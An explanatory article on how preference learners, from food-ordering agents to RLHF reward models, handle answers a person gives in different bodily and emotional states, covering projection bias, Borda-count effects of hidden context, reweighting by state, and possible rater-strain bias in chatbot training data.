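# Learning a person's preferences from judgments made in different bodily and emotional states

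## Why one person gives different answers in different states

A preference learner is any system that estimates what a person values from their choices, ratings or comparisons, whether it recommends films, books travel or trains a chatbot on human ratings. A person's answers shift with their bodily and emotional condition, but preference learners usually treat them as evidence of something fairly stable. People rank the dishes on a menu differently when they are hungry than after eating, and pain, fear, fatigue and craving have similar effects on other choices. People also predict these shifts badly, so what they say about next week partly reflects how they feel today. Designers therefore have to decide which conditions to ask in, whether to record the condition, and what to do with answers that disagree.

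### An assistant that takes lunch orders

Food ordering is an everyday case, and AI systems already do it. In September 2026, the delivery company DoorDash opened an AI agent to US customers who join a waitlist, according to The News International's *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent* (2026). The customer texts a craving or a mood, the agent proposes a cart from local menus, and the customer confirms it in the chat. The agent also learns habits from past orders, so a customer can text "get my usual", and the agent may text first to ask whether the customer needs their regular coffee.

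Suppose a customer texts such an agent at 11:45, before lunch, and asks for a burger and fries today and every Thursday from now on. At 1:30, after eating, the customer texts again to ask for salads in future. Both messages are sincere. When the customer asks for "the usual" on Thursday, the agent has to work out what that means.

Real lunch orders vary in the same direction, though less. VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* (2016), first analysed 1,389 orders by 394 employees of the health-care company Humana. Each extra hour between placing an order and picking it up was associated with about 38 fewer calories, in lunches that averaged 551. The employees had chosen their own ordering times, so the researchers followed up with experiments. In one, at a university, people ordered lunch either before or after a morning class, and those who ordered before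 it chose about 100 fewer calories, roughly 10%. Self-reported hunger explained part of the gap. Delay probably explains some of the rest, since people tend to choose more prudently for later than for now. It is hard to separate the two influences in the Humana records, because early orders nearly always had long delays too. An agent that compares its morning orders with its noon orders has the same difficulty.

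### Hot states, cold states and u(c,s)

A visceral state is a passing bodily or emotional condition, such as hunger, thirst, pain, fatigue, fear or craving, that changes what a person wants. A person is in a hot state when such a condition is strong, and in a cold state when it is weak or absent. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) defines these conditions as ones that feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and alter how attractive goods and actions are relative to one another. It distinguishes them from tastes, which undergo slow, lasting changes through experience and reflection. Hunger comes and goes within hours, depends on circumstances such as a missed meal, and leaves no permanent mark on a person's dispositions.

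It is often sensible to give weight to a visceral state. Eating when hungry is reasonable, and leaving work early when slightly sleepy is not foolish. Loewenstein argued that problems arise at higher intensities, when the state crowds out other goals.

A preference learner needs to know which kinds of choice a hot state affects, because those are the answers that need a label. Loewenstein expected ordinary hunger to affect few choices beyond those about food. A hungry person would favour food now over food later, but would probably choose between money now and money later just as a sated person does. Severe hunger seems to affect more kinds of choice. In the MIT lecture *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias*, Schilbach (2020) quotes records from the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45, whose underfed subjects bought old books, second-hand clothes and knick-knacks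 that they could barely afford, and were often puzzled afterwards about why.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, write a person's utility at a given moment as u(c,s), where c is what the person consumes and s is the state, meaning everything else that affects how much the person gets out of it. The state can include mood, peer pressure and an addiction built up by past consumption, as well as hunger and pain. Utility that depends on both c and s is called state-dependent. In Schilbach's example, a burger is worth $5 to a person who is hungry and $1 to the same person when full. These values don't contradict each other, because the person is in a different state each time.

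### Three states to keep apart

The notation has room for only one state, but three different states can affect one answer. The judgment state is the one the person is in when answering. The outcome state is the one the person will be in when the chosen thing arrives. The third is the state the person was in when they last tried the thing. Suppose the customer, full after lunch, orders dinner for seven o'clock from a restaurant where they have eaten only once, after a long hike. The judgment state is fullness, the outcome state will be ordinary evening hunger, and the customer remembers the food only from a time when they were ravenous.

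When people judge something in one state but will experience it in another, they are prone to projection bias: they predict that their tastes in the other state will be closer to their present tastes than they turn out to be. The strength of this bias, α, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When people judge something from memory, they are prone to attribution bias, in which they credit the thing itself with pleasure or displeasure that came from the state they were in when they experienced it. The strength of this bias is γ. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) give the example of a diner who overrates a restaurant after trying it while hungry. Schilbach adds the examples of a film seen while tired and a zoo visited in the rain.

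The errors can offset each other. Fullness lowers the customer's estimate of tonight's dinner and the memory of the hike raises it, so an estimate that looks about right may contain both errors. Asking again at seven o'clock would remove only the error caused by fullness.

### Changed tastes and mistaken forecasts

A learner should preserve real differences in taste but correct mistaken forecasts. Schilbach's burger example shows both. A person who has just eaten lunch would pay $1 for a burger now and, once hungry again this evening, would pay $5. If they have a projection bias of α = 3/4 and are asked after lunch what the evening burger will be worth, they will say $2. The $1 and $5 are the burger's true values in the two states, but the $2 is a mistaken forecast. An agent that stored $2 as the value of a burger at dinner would order the wrong dinner.

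The notation suggests a way to tell bad forecasts from differences in taste. Utility, u(c,s), depends on what arrives and on the outcome state, but not on the judgment state. So if the answer changes with the judgment state while the outcome and the outcome state stay fixed, at least one of the answers is a bad forecast. If the answer changes with the outcome state while the judgment state stays fixed, the person is reporting a difference in taste, perhaps an understated one. One experiment on office workers' snacks varied both states at once.

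This test shows that someone has made an error, but not which answer was wrong. Loewenstein and colleagues treat an answer as true when the person's state while judging matches their state at the time of the outcome. That is reasonable for snacks and burgers, but more doubtful for intense states. In an earlier paper, Loewenstein argues that people in such states often knowingly act against what they regard as their own interest. He cites a former heroin user who, after a long abstinence, rushed out to buy the drug while aware that this was disastrous. The man's judgment state and outcome state matched, yet few people would call the purchase the best evidence of what he valued. A matched answer is good evidence of how much a person will want something at the time, but weaker evidence of whether the person, on reflection, is glad to have it.

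Tastes can also change permanently, through ageing, habit or adaptation to new circumstances. Two customers may both turn down a burger, one because they had lunch an hour ago and the other because they have gradually lost their taste for meat over the past year. The first customer's burger orders from last week are still a good guide to what they will want this evening, but the agent should disregard the second customer's.

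### How comparisons become scores

Many preference learners work from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as the dominant way of turning such comparisons into scores. In the version that opens the account in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every option has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If a burger has strength 4 and a salad strength 1, the person picks the burger with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Practitioners usually work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the score r, and the same rule becomes

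P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A score gap of zero gives even odds. The burger's score is higher than the salad's by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, which again gives an 80% chance of preferring the burger.

A learner runs this calculation backwards, searching for the scores that make a record of choices most probable. If the customer picks the burger in 8 of 10 comparisons before lunch, the best-fitting gap is 1.39 in the burger's favour. If the customer picks it in only 3 of 10 after lunch, the best-fitting gap is 0.85 in favour of the salad. Engineers who train large AI systems do the same on a much larger scale. They train a reward model on preference data to score outputs or actions, then train another system to maximise those scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training the reward model as logistic regression on score differences.

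Adding 10 to both the burger's score and the salad's leaves every prediction unchanged, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons therefore can't show whether hunger makes the customer enjoy every dish more by the same amount. Such a uniform change would also do less harm to the person's planning. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that their simple form of projection bias cannot make people depart from their own plans when the differences in utility between options are the same in every state.

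Hunger does change those differences, and whether the learner can represent the change depends on its data. Pukdee and colleagues write the score as r(x,y), where y is the option and x is the context of the comparison. If x includes the time since the last meal, one model can represent both differences, 1.39 in favor of the burger before lunch and 0.85 in favor of the salad after. If x leaves out hunger, the model has to fit a single difference to both sets of answers. Hunger is then hidden context, meaning that it affects the answers but is missing from the learner's data.

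### Four approaches

The most direct remedy is matched-state elicitation, which means asking people about a choice when they are in the state they will be in when it takes effect. For example, the agent asks about dinner at dinner time, when the customer is about as hungry as they will be when they eat. Alternatively, the agent can accept answers given in any state and record the state as context, so that the learner can fit different scores for different conditions.

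Designers can also model projection explicitly. The learner takes the full customer's offer of $2 for tonight's burger, estimates how strongly this person projects, and works back to $5. The fourth approach lets a person in each state adopt self-binding rules, which govern what happens in the other state. VanEpps and colleagues quote an account of a corporate dining room that took lunch orders at about ten in the morning and served people only what they had ordered.

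### When the states really conflict

An agent often doesn't need to combine a person's answers from different states. Suppose the customer eats one meal when hungry and another when full, and neither meal affects the other. If the agent adds up the value of the two meals, the best plan is the customer's favourite meal for each state, whatever positive weight the hungry state gets. The agent can therefore follow the customer's preferences in their current state.

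The weights matter when one choice has to serve several states. For example, a standing order might deliver a $3 burger every day at noon, whether or not the customer is hungry. With Schilbach's values, the burger is worth $5 on hungry days and $1 on the others. If the customer is hungry on a fraction p of days, the average value is 1 + 4p dollars, so the order is worth its price only if p is above one half. This calculation assumes that a dollar matters equally in both states, as it does in his example. "Get my usual" is a looser standing instruction, and the confirmation step in DoorDash's chat lets the customer decline the order if they don't want it in their current state.

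Durable purchases raise the same problem and add a bias towards buying. People use a coat or a car in many states but buy it in one. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that buying is much easier than "un-buying". A shopper who can buy on any day will end up with an unneeded coat if they overvalue it enough to buy it just once, but will miss a worthwhile one only if they undervalue it every day. If the chance of overvaluing a coat that much is one in ten each day, independently of other days, the chance of doing so at least once in a month is about 96%. Being able to return purchases limits the harm, which is why Schilbach considers projection bias in catalogue orders relatively unimportant and looks to addiction and marriage for serious cases.

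Some choices made in one state have harmful effects in another. In an example from Loewenstein and colleagues, a student who smokes under stress expects to quit after graduating, but each cigarette strengthens the addiction the student will still have then. An agent that always acted on the preferences of the current state would satisfy each craving and help cause the next one.

During childbirth, women make an irreversible choice about pain relief in a severe hot state. Loewenstein describes a study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during delivery. A majority preferred to do without it, but most of them changed their minds, and only after labour had begun and they were in pain. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds. Schilbach adds that women regret the choice afterwards, and asks his students whether the physician must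 follow the woman's earlier request to withhold anaesthesia or her later request for it. A better forecast might have settled the matter before labour if she had underestimated the pain. But if she foresaw it accurately and still wanted to go without, the physician has to decide which request counts.

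## Theory: what a learner recovers when it pools answers across states

When a lunch agent keeps no record of hunger, standard preference learning gives each dish a single score that is closer to a vote count than to an average of what the dish is worth to the customer when hungry and when full. Each answer counts as one vote, so a state's influence on the score depends on how many answers the agent happened to collect while the customer was in it.

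### Hidden context as a formula

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write utility as u(a,z), where a is an option that the learner sees and z is the hidden context. In a pool of annotators, z might be the identity of the person answering or the day of the week. For the lunch customer it is mainly hunger. Each answer comes with its own value of z, but the learner sees only how often a beats b across all of them:

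P(a chosen over b) = share of answers in which u(a,z) > u(b,z), counting ties as half

In this formula, people always pick the option they value more at that moment. The formula also covers a Bradley-Terry customer, who sometimes picks the less valued dish, if z includes the momentary fluctuations behind such choices.

Hidden context causes fewer problems when people can give numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the customer reported what each dish was worth, least-squares regression on those reports would converge on each dish's average utility, even if the data didn't record hunger. A comparison shows which dish the customer preferred but not by how much, and most of the problems described below arise because that information is missing.

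### Why scores follow the number of wins

The central theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a learner that can give each option any score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank options by their total wins. Any set of scores gives a predicted number of wins for each option. If an option won more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it won less often, lowering the score does. At the best-fitting scores neither change helps, so every option's predicted total equals its actual total. Let f(t) be the predicted total for an option with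 score t against the whole field, counting a meeting with itself as half a win so that every option faces the same field. This function always rises with t. Each option's actual total, with the same half win added, equals f of its score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

The fitted scores reproduce each option's total number of wins, but not necessarily the results for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options, illustrated here as lunches. A curry is worth 10 to the customer on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest. A sandwich is worth 3 on 90% of occasions and 1 on the rest, and soup is always worth 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Suppose the customer compares each pair 100 times. The curry beats the sandwich 60 times and the soup 60 times, for 120 wins, while the sandwich beats the curry 40 times and the soup 90 times, for 130. The learner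 ranks the sandwich first, although the curry is worth more than twice as much on average and beats the sandwich in most of their direct comparisons. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for the sandwich, 1.03 for the curry and 0 for the soup. With these scores, the predicted rate at which the sandwich beats the curry is 54%, but the actual rate was 40%.

The curry would still get 120 wins if it were worth 4 on its good days instead of 10, but its average would fall to 2.4 and the sandwich would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, Borda count replaces an option's utility in each context with its standing among the options there, then averages the standings. Very strong wants therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

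Borda count dampens a craving for heroin, which few people would want to count at full strength. It also dampens the preference for relief of a patient in severe pain, which may be just as intense and entirely sound. Explicit rules for weighing states could treat the two differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learner still ranks options by average utility if the deviations that hidden context causes are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for each. Momentary wavering may come close to meeting these conditions, but hunger doesn't, because it raises the value of all filling dishes together and raises the burger's value more than the salad's.

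### How the questioning schedule decides between A and B

With only two options, Borda count reduces to a simple majority: the learner prefers whichever option the customer picked more than half the time. Suppose that in the cold state A is worth 1 less than B, and in the hot state 3 more. The customer answers by the Bradley-Terry rule in both states, so they choose A 26.9% of the time when cold and 95.3% of the time when hot. If 30% of the answers come from the hot state, then

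average utility gap = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−1) = +0.2, in favour of A

pooled chance of choosing A = 0.3 × 0.953 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.474

A loses slightly more often than it wins in the pooled answers, so the learner scores B about 0.10 higher than A and picks B.

This happens because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences more than weak ones. The hot preference is three times as strong as the cold one in utility. But it moves the choice probability 45 percentage points from an even split, while the cold preference moves it 23 points the other way, a ratio of only about two. A hot minority large enough to win on utility can therefore lose on votes.

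| Share of hot answers | Average utility gap (A minus B) | Pooled chance of choosing A | Better on average | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | 0.41 | B | B |
| 25% | 0 | 0.44 | tie | B |
| 30% | +0.2 | 0.47 | A | B |
| 33.8% | +0.35 | 0.50 | A | tie |
| 40% | +0.6 | 0.54 | A | A |

The two criteria disagree when the hot share is between 25% and about 34%. This band narrows as the answers get noisier, because a customer who wavers over small differences but not large ones reveals something about the size of those differences. If the customer always chose the better option for their current state, A would need half the answers to be hot, and the band would run from 25% to 50%. With twice the original noise, it would end at about 28%.

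Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case version of the same pattern for pools of people. They compare the best achievable average utility with what a system achieves after training on Bradley-Terry scores. As people's choices respond more sharply to utility, the worst-case ratio of the first to the second grows at least in proportion to that sharpness. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that Nash learning, which trains a system to win comparisons against rival systems instead of using scores, achieves the best possible guarantee. Its worst-case ratio still grows, but about half as fast as the sharpness.

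Every row of the table describes the same customer, and the rows differ only in when the agent asked. An agent that texts mostly after lunch might collect 20% hot answers and learn to order B, while one that texts mostly at 11:45 might collect 40% and learn to order A. Whoever schedules the questions also sets the weights on the two states, perhaps without intending to. Numerical ratings would not fix this, since regression also averages over whatever mix of states the answers came from.

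With three or more options, the agent's choice of which dishes to compare also affects the ranking it learns. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally common types of user disagree about two responses. Raising a third response's share of the comparison set from 2% to 4% reverses the learner's ranking of the first two, however much data it has. The arithmetic is the same if the two types are one person in two states. The paper also applies its model to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Sampling the alternatives differently could change the ranking in 306 of them, though the disagreements there were between political groups.

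### What pooled answers leave undetermined

A better fitting method would not recover the average from the same data. Consider a second customer who has no hot and cold states and always values A at 0.104 less than B. This customer also picks A 47.4% of the time. The first customer is better off with A on average and the second with B, but no amount of pooled data can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. Their proof assumes that people choose without random error, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice.

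The obstacle is that the agent receives each answer with no link to the others. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of answers from the same person lets a learner estimate how much people differ, and so partly correct its scores. For states, linking answers by customer isn't enough, because the same customer appears in both states. The agent needs to link answers from the same sitting, when hunger has had no time to change. Suppose it asks each customer two equivalent questions in one sitting. The customer with two states picks A both times in 32% of sittings, because a hot sitting usually produces two votes for A. The customer without states does so in 22%, so the agent can tell the two customers apart without recording hunger.

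This works only if the two questions are equivalent and the customer answers them independently. Someone who hears the same question twice in a minute will probably repeat their answer to be consistent, which would look like the effect of a hidden state. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another source of information about how strongly people feel. Some models are designed to infer the hidden state itself.

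### Reweighting answers by state

If the agent does record the state, it can correct for the schedule afterwards. Survey researchers make a similar correction, called post-stratification, when their sample contains too many people from one group. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this method to annotators. It weights each annotator by their group's share of the target population divided by the group's share of the sample, then copies entries in proportion to the weights.

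For the lunch customer, the groups are states. Suppose the customer is hot on 30% of the occasions when the meal arrives, but gave 60% of their answers in that state because the agent tends to text before lunch. Each hot answer gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and each cold answer gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. This weighting lowers the pooled chance of choosing A from 68% to 47%.

The weighted answers now reflect the chosen mix of states, but the learner switches from A to B, even though A is better on average. The unweighted record gave the right answer by accident, because too many hot answers made up for the compression of the hot preference. Reweighting corrects only the schedule. To recover the average as well, the learner has to fit separate scores in each state, +3 and −1, and average them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Shirali and colleagues recommend the same approach for types of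 user, with a separate reward model trained for each type and the outputs averaged. Averaging scores also assumes that a point means the same thing in every state. If hunger makes the customer more decisive without making them care more, the hot gap of 3 will overstate their preference.

Reweighting requires a state label on every answer and some answers from each state that matters, since the agent can't reweight answers it never collected. The agent does not need to know the customer's state when it later places an order, but it does need a target mix of states, which someone has to choose. For lunch, the mix at the times when the customer eats is a reasonable choice, but the right mix is less obvious for a decision whose effects last for years. Weighting also reduces precision. In the example above, by the usual formula for unequal weights, 100 answers carry about as much information as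 73 equally weighted ones.

The weights also do not remove projection bias. A hungry customer's forecast of what they will want after lunch is still inaccurate whatever weight it gets.

### Strained raters in chatbot training

Companies that train chatbots on human ratings also pool answers given in many states, but the person giving the answer is usually not the person it affects. The lunch customer will eat the meal, so both hunger and fullness may deserve some weight. A rater compares two draft replies on behalf of a user, so the learner should normally give no weight to the rater's exhaustion.

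Raters' answers change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in two datasets had a systematic direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute such instability to raters lacking an opinion, constructing judgments on the spot or having unclear criteria. Changes in mood or fatigue might also contribute, but retest figures alone can't separate their effects from those of the other causes.

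Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what would follow if raters' states did matter. They focus mainly on sustained strain, such as that from reading prompts about abuse or suicide, or from shifts spent labelling violent material before returning to ordinary comparisons. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule with scores that depend on state, as with the customer choosing between A and B.

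Let p₀ be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers response y to response y′. Strain changes that chance by δ, and a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters. The pooled chance is then

(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves by 3 points, say from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't shrink this shift, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, and these all point the same way.

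Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also err together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure the consequence with the design effect, a quantity from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the 3-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect. For an even split, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48, which is more than twice the shift an auditor would be looking for.

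A reward model that fits the pooled preference exactly turns the shift into a difference in reward:

Δr = ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12

The same 3 points do more when raters already agree. Moving from 0.90 to 0.93 changes the reward gap by about 0.39.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from its original behaviour. At the ideal optimum, the shift multiplies the odds of producing y instead of y′ by exp(Δr/λ). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not fix a value for λ. If it is 1, a Δr of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 1.13. If it is 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a 53% preference among raters leads a chatbot that would have produced the two responses equally often to produce y about 77% of the time.

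But the penalty amplifies genuine preferences by the same rule. With λ at 0.1, a real reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and a shift of 0.12 in either direction from strain would make little difference to the result. The bias matters most when raters otherwise value two responses almost equally. The choice between comforting someone a little longer and suggesting help a little sooner could well be such a case.

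Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values of f, δ and ρ for illustration, and no study has measured such a shift in preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, which share some employers and working conditions with preference rating. This evidence makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show whether δ is 15 points, 1 point or zero.

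### Five predictions and an audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also guess at the direction of the bias. They suggest that strained raters favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and delay advice. In their five predictions, they contrast this pattern with general training towards a warm tone, which they assume would raise warmth about equally on all kinds of prompt.

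| Prediction | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content accumulates | Companies' records of individual raters |
| The pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral ones | Publicly available models |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions diverge most on emotional prompts | Models with documented differences in raters or conditions |
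| On distress prompts, affected models validate more for each move towards advice or resources | The same |
| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support where others give formulaic refusals | The same |

Only the first prediction is about the raters themselves. Even if validation rose with exposure, exposure might not be the cause, because raters who have seen more distressing content may also have been doing different tasks.

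The proposed audit examines models from outside. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses per prompt from each model. Software measures features such as the density of validating phrases, how early the first one appears, and the ratio of validation to redirection. Auditors repeat the run without a system prompt, because a developer's standing instructions could mask behavior learned in training. For the trauma and loneliness prompts, they also compare the models' responses with human replies from peer-support forums. Those forums have strong norms of validation, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend a second, more clinical baseline where possible.

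A pilot would first test the measurement method on three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. Automated classifications must agree with human reference labels (a Cohen's kappa above 0.6), and the gap between distress and neutral prompts must differ between stages by a standardised effect above 0.3. Using the same base model throughout rules out some other explanations for a difference, but the training data still change between stages. Because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for the second stage, the pilot could detect an emotional style passing from one model to another, but a positive result would not be evidence about distressed human raters.

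The wider audit has a similar limitation, since a model's warm tone may come from its developers' deliberate choices, its system prompt or its architecture. Rating logs would provide more direct evidence. If strain affects raters' judgments, their preferences should drift within long sessions and after runs of distressing prompts, even after analysts account for changes in topic, rating instructions and model version. If the preferences don't drift, the hypothesis loses much of its support.

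An experiment could measure δ directly by having the same raters judge equivalent pairs of responses under neutral and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose such controlled comparisons, but warn that the experiments would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

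## Theory: ways to weigh states that disagree

Suppose the lunch agent labels every answer with the customer's state and has measured exactly how much the customer values each dish when full and when hungry. The questioning schedule then no longer sets the weights on the two states by accident, so the agent's designers have to choose the weights or find a rule that doesn't use them.

The customer wants to place a standing order with a restaurant for the same dish every working day. The options are a salad (X), a rice bowl (Y) and a burger (Z). When lunch arrives, the customer is not hungry (the cold state) on 80% of days and hungry (the hot state) on the other 20%.

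| | Value when cold | Value when hot |
|---|---|---|
| X, salad | 10 | 2 |
| Y, rice bowl | 7 | 6 |
| Z, burger | 3 | 9 |

The customer likes the salad best when cold and the burger best when hot. The rice bowl comes second in both states.

### Weighting by time spent in each state

One rule multiplies each value by the share of time the customer spends in that state:

score of X = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

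The rice bowl scores 6.8 and the burger 4.2, so the agent orders salads. It would order salads for any cold share above 57%, the rice bowl between 43% and 57%, and the burger below 43%.

If hot and cold are outcome states, this score is the average value of a lunch, which is a good reason to use it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a philosophical book about decisions by people whose values change, describes someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream by Friday. Throughout the week, this person values the pleasure of eating, and only its source changes, so it makes sense to add up the pleasure from each day.

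Pettigrew objects to using the same sum for every change of values. In one of his examples, a woman badly wants to have written a novel, but she will stop caring about this once she has finished it. She never has what she wants while she wants it, so writing the book adds nothing to the sum, even though it seems rational for her to write it. Similarly, when the lunch customer is full, they may care about eating well on hungry days too, and a sum of momentary satisfactions leaves that out.

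An agent can also raise the sum by changing the person. If it kept the customer from ever being hungry at noon, the salad's average would rise from 8.4 to 10. A mid-morning snack would do this harmlessly, but anything else that makes a person easier to please would also raise the sum. Pettigrew argues that such a rule gives too little weight to what the person values now.

Weighting states by the share of time a person spends in them is harder to justify when hot and cold are judgment states, in which the person judges the same outcome differently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider a rule that follows whichever choice a person makes most often, and they find two problems with it. Frequency can be counted in several ways, and people may judge best in a rare condition. Both problems arise with pain relief in childbirth. Labour takes up a tiny share of a woman's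 life but nearly all of the hours in which the anaesthetic would work, so the weight on her hot state could be near zero or near one, depending on which hours are counted. She may also understand the pain properly only while she is in it.

### Equal weights

With equal weights, the salad and the burger each score 6 and the rice bowl scores 6.5, so the agent orders rice bowls. This rule prevents a long-lasting state from outweighing a short one, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which state should count more.

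Equal weighting requires someone to decide how many states there are. Suppose the designers split the cold state into "rested" and "tired", and the customer's tastes in food are the same in both. With a third of the weight on each of the three states, the salad scores 7.3, the rice bowl 6.7 and the burger 5, so the agent switches to salads although nothing about the customer has changed. Weighting states by the share of time the customer spends in them avoids this problem, because the shares of the two new states add up to the share of the old one.

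Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group and recommends a weighted average of their utilities, but he denies that rationality requires equal weights. In his main example, Aneri is choosing between police work, which she currently values at 3, and conservation work, which she values at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and police work will rise to 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same. Equal weights on her present and future selves favour the police by 6.5 to 5, although she now prefers conservation. Pettigrew worries that requiring equal weights would alienate some people from their own decisions. He thinks a person may weight their selves equally, but may also reasonably give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to, for example through shared memories or values.

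Closeness helps less in choosing between hunger and fullness. The customer has almost the same memories, beliefs and plans at noon and at two o'clock, so there is little reason to discount either state. Both states also keep coming back, so neither is always the present one. Any standing order will sometimes arrive when the customer would rather have something else.

Some hot states may not deserve any weight. Pettigrew suggests that a tempted person keeps their underlying values while a visceral urge interferes with acting on them. On this view, a smoker's craving doesn't express their values, just as a hand tremor doesn't. Economists often model temptation as a brief change in preferences, but Pettigrew thinks this misses the inner conflict. Ordinary hunger differs from such cravings because a burger really is more enjoyable to a hungry person.

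### Is a point worth the same in both states?

Both weighted sums assume that one point of value means the same amount in the hot state as in the cold one. Multiplying the hot values by four gives 8, 24 and 36. The 80/20 scores are then 9.6 for the salad, 10.4 for the rice bowl and 9.6 for the burger, so the agent switches from salads to rice bowls. The rice bowl scores highest when the multiplier is between 3 and about 5.3, and the burger scores highest above that.

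The customer's choices within each state can't show which scale is right. The standard method measures how strongly people want things by the risks they will take to get them. When full, this customer finds the rice bowl as good as a gamble with a 57% chance of the salad and a 43% chance of the burger. If the burger scores 3 and the salad 10, the rice bowl scores 7, which is 57% of the way between them. When hungry, the customer finds it as good as a 57% chance of the burger and a 43% chance of the salad. If the salad scores 2 and the burger 9, the rice bowl now scores 6. But scores of 8 for the salad, 36 for the burger and 24 for the rice bowl fit equally well, because the customer would accept the same gambles on either scale.

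Economists have the same problem when they compare people. If one diner values a meal at 6 and another values it at 4, the numbers don't show who wants it more, because each diner's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. One proposed solution gives everyone's worst option a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. Pettigrew objects that people could then raise the measured value of a lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, since everything between the new worst option and the best would move up. If applied to states, the rule would also give mild and desperate preferences the same range, which would hide the difference in intensity that the designers want to measure.

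Another solution is to measure preferences in both states against something whose value stays the same. Money might work for lunch, since Loewenstein expected ordinary hunger to affect few choices beyond those about food. Suppose the customer would pay $7 to replace the burger with the salad when full. If they would pay $7 to swap back when hungry, the original scale is right, and if they would pay $28, the multiplied scale is right. The method is less reliable for severe states, since a patient in agony who offers everything they own may want relief that much or may have stopped caring about money.

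A yardstick of this kind gives the states a common unit but not a common zero, which is enough as long as the mix of states is the same whichever option is chosen. For example, adding 5 to every hot value raises all three 80/20 scores by 1, so their ranking doesn't change. But if salads left the customer hungrier the next day, the choice of dish would change the number of hot days, and Pettigrew shows that such comparisons also need a common zero.

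### What memory can add

Unlike two strangers, the customer has been in both states and can try to compare them from experience. The economist John Harsanyi proposed asking people whether they would rather be one person with one outcome or another person with a different outcome. The agent could similarly ask whether the customer would rather be hungry with a salad or full with a burger.

Pettigrew doubts that people can always imagine a distant future self well enough to answer such questions. He prefers a more modest method, in which a person compares how much their liking for one thing changed with how much more they liked one thing than another before the change. The lunch customer might report that hunger raises the burger's appeal by twice the 3-point gap between the salad and the rice bowl when they are full, which takes the burger from 3 to 9. They might add that hunger lowers the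 salad's appeal by twice the 4-point gap between the rice bowl and the burger when they are full, which takes the salad from 10 to 2. These two comparisons fix the zero and the unit of the hot scale, and the gamble described earlier then places the rice bowl at 6.

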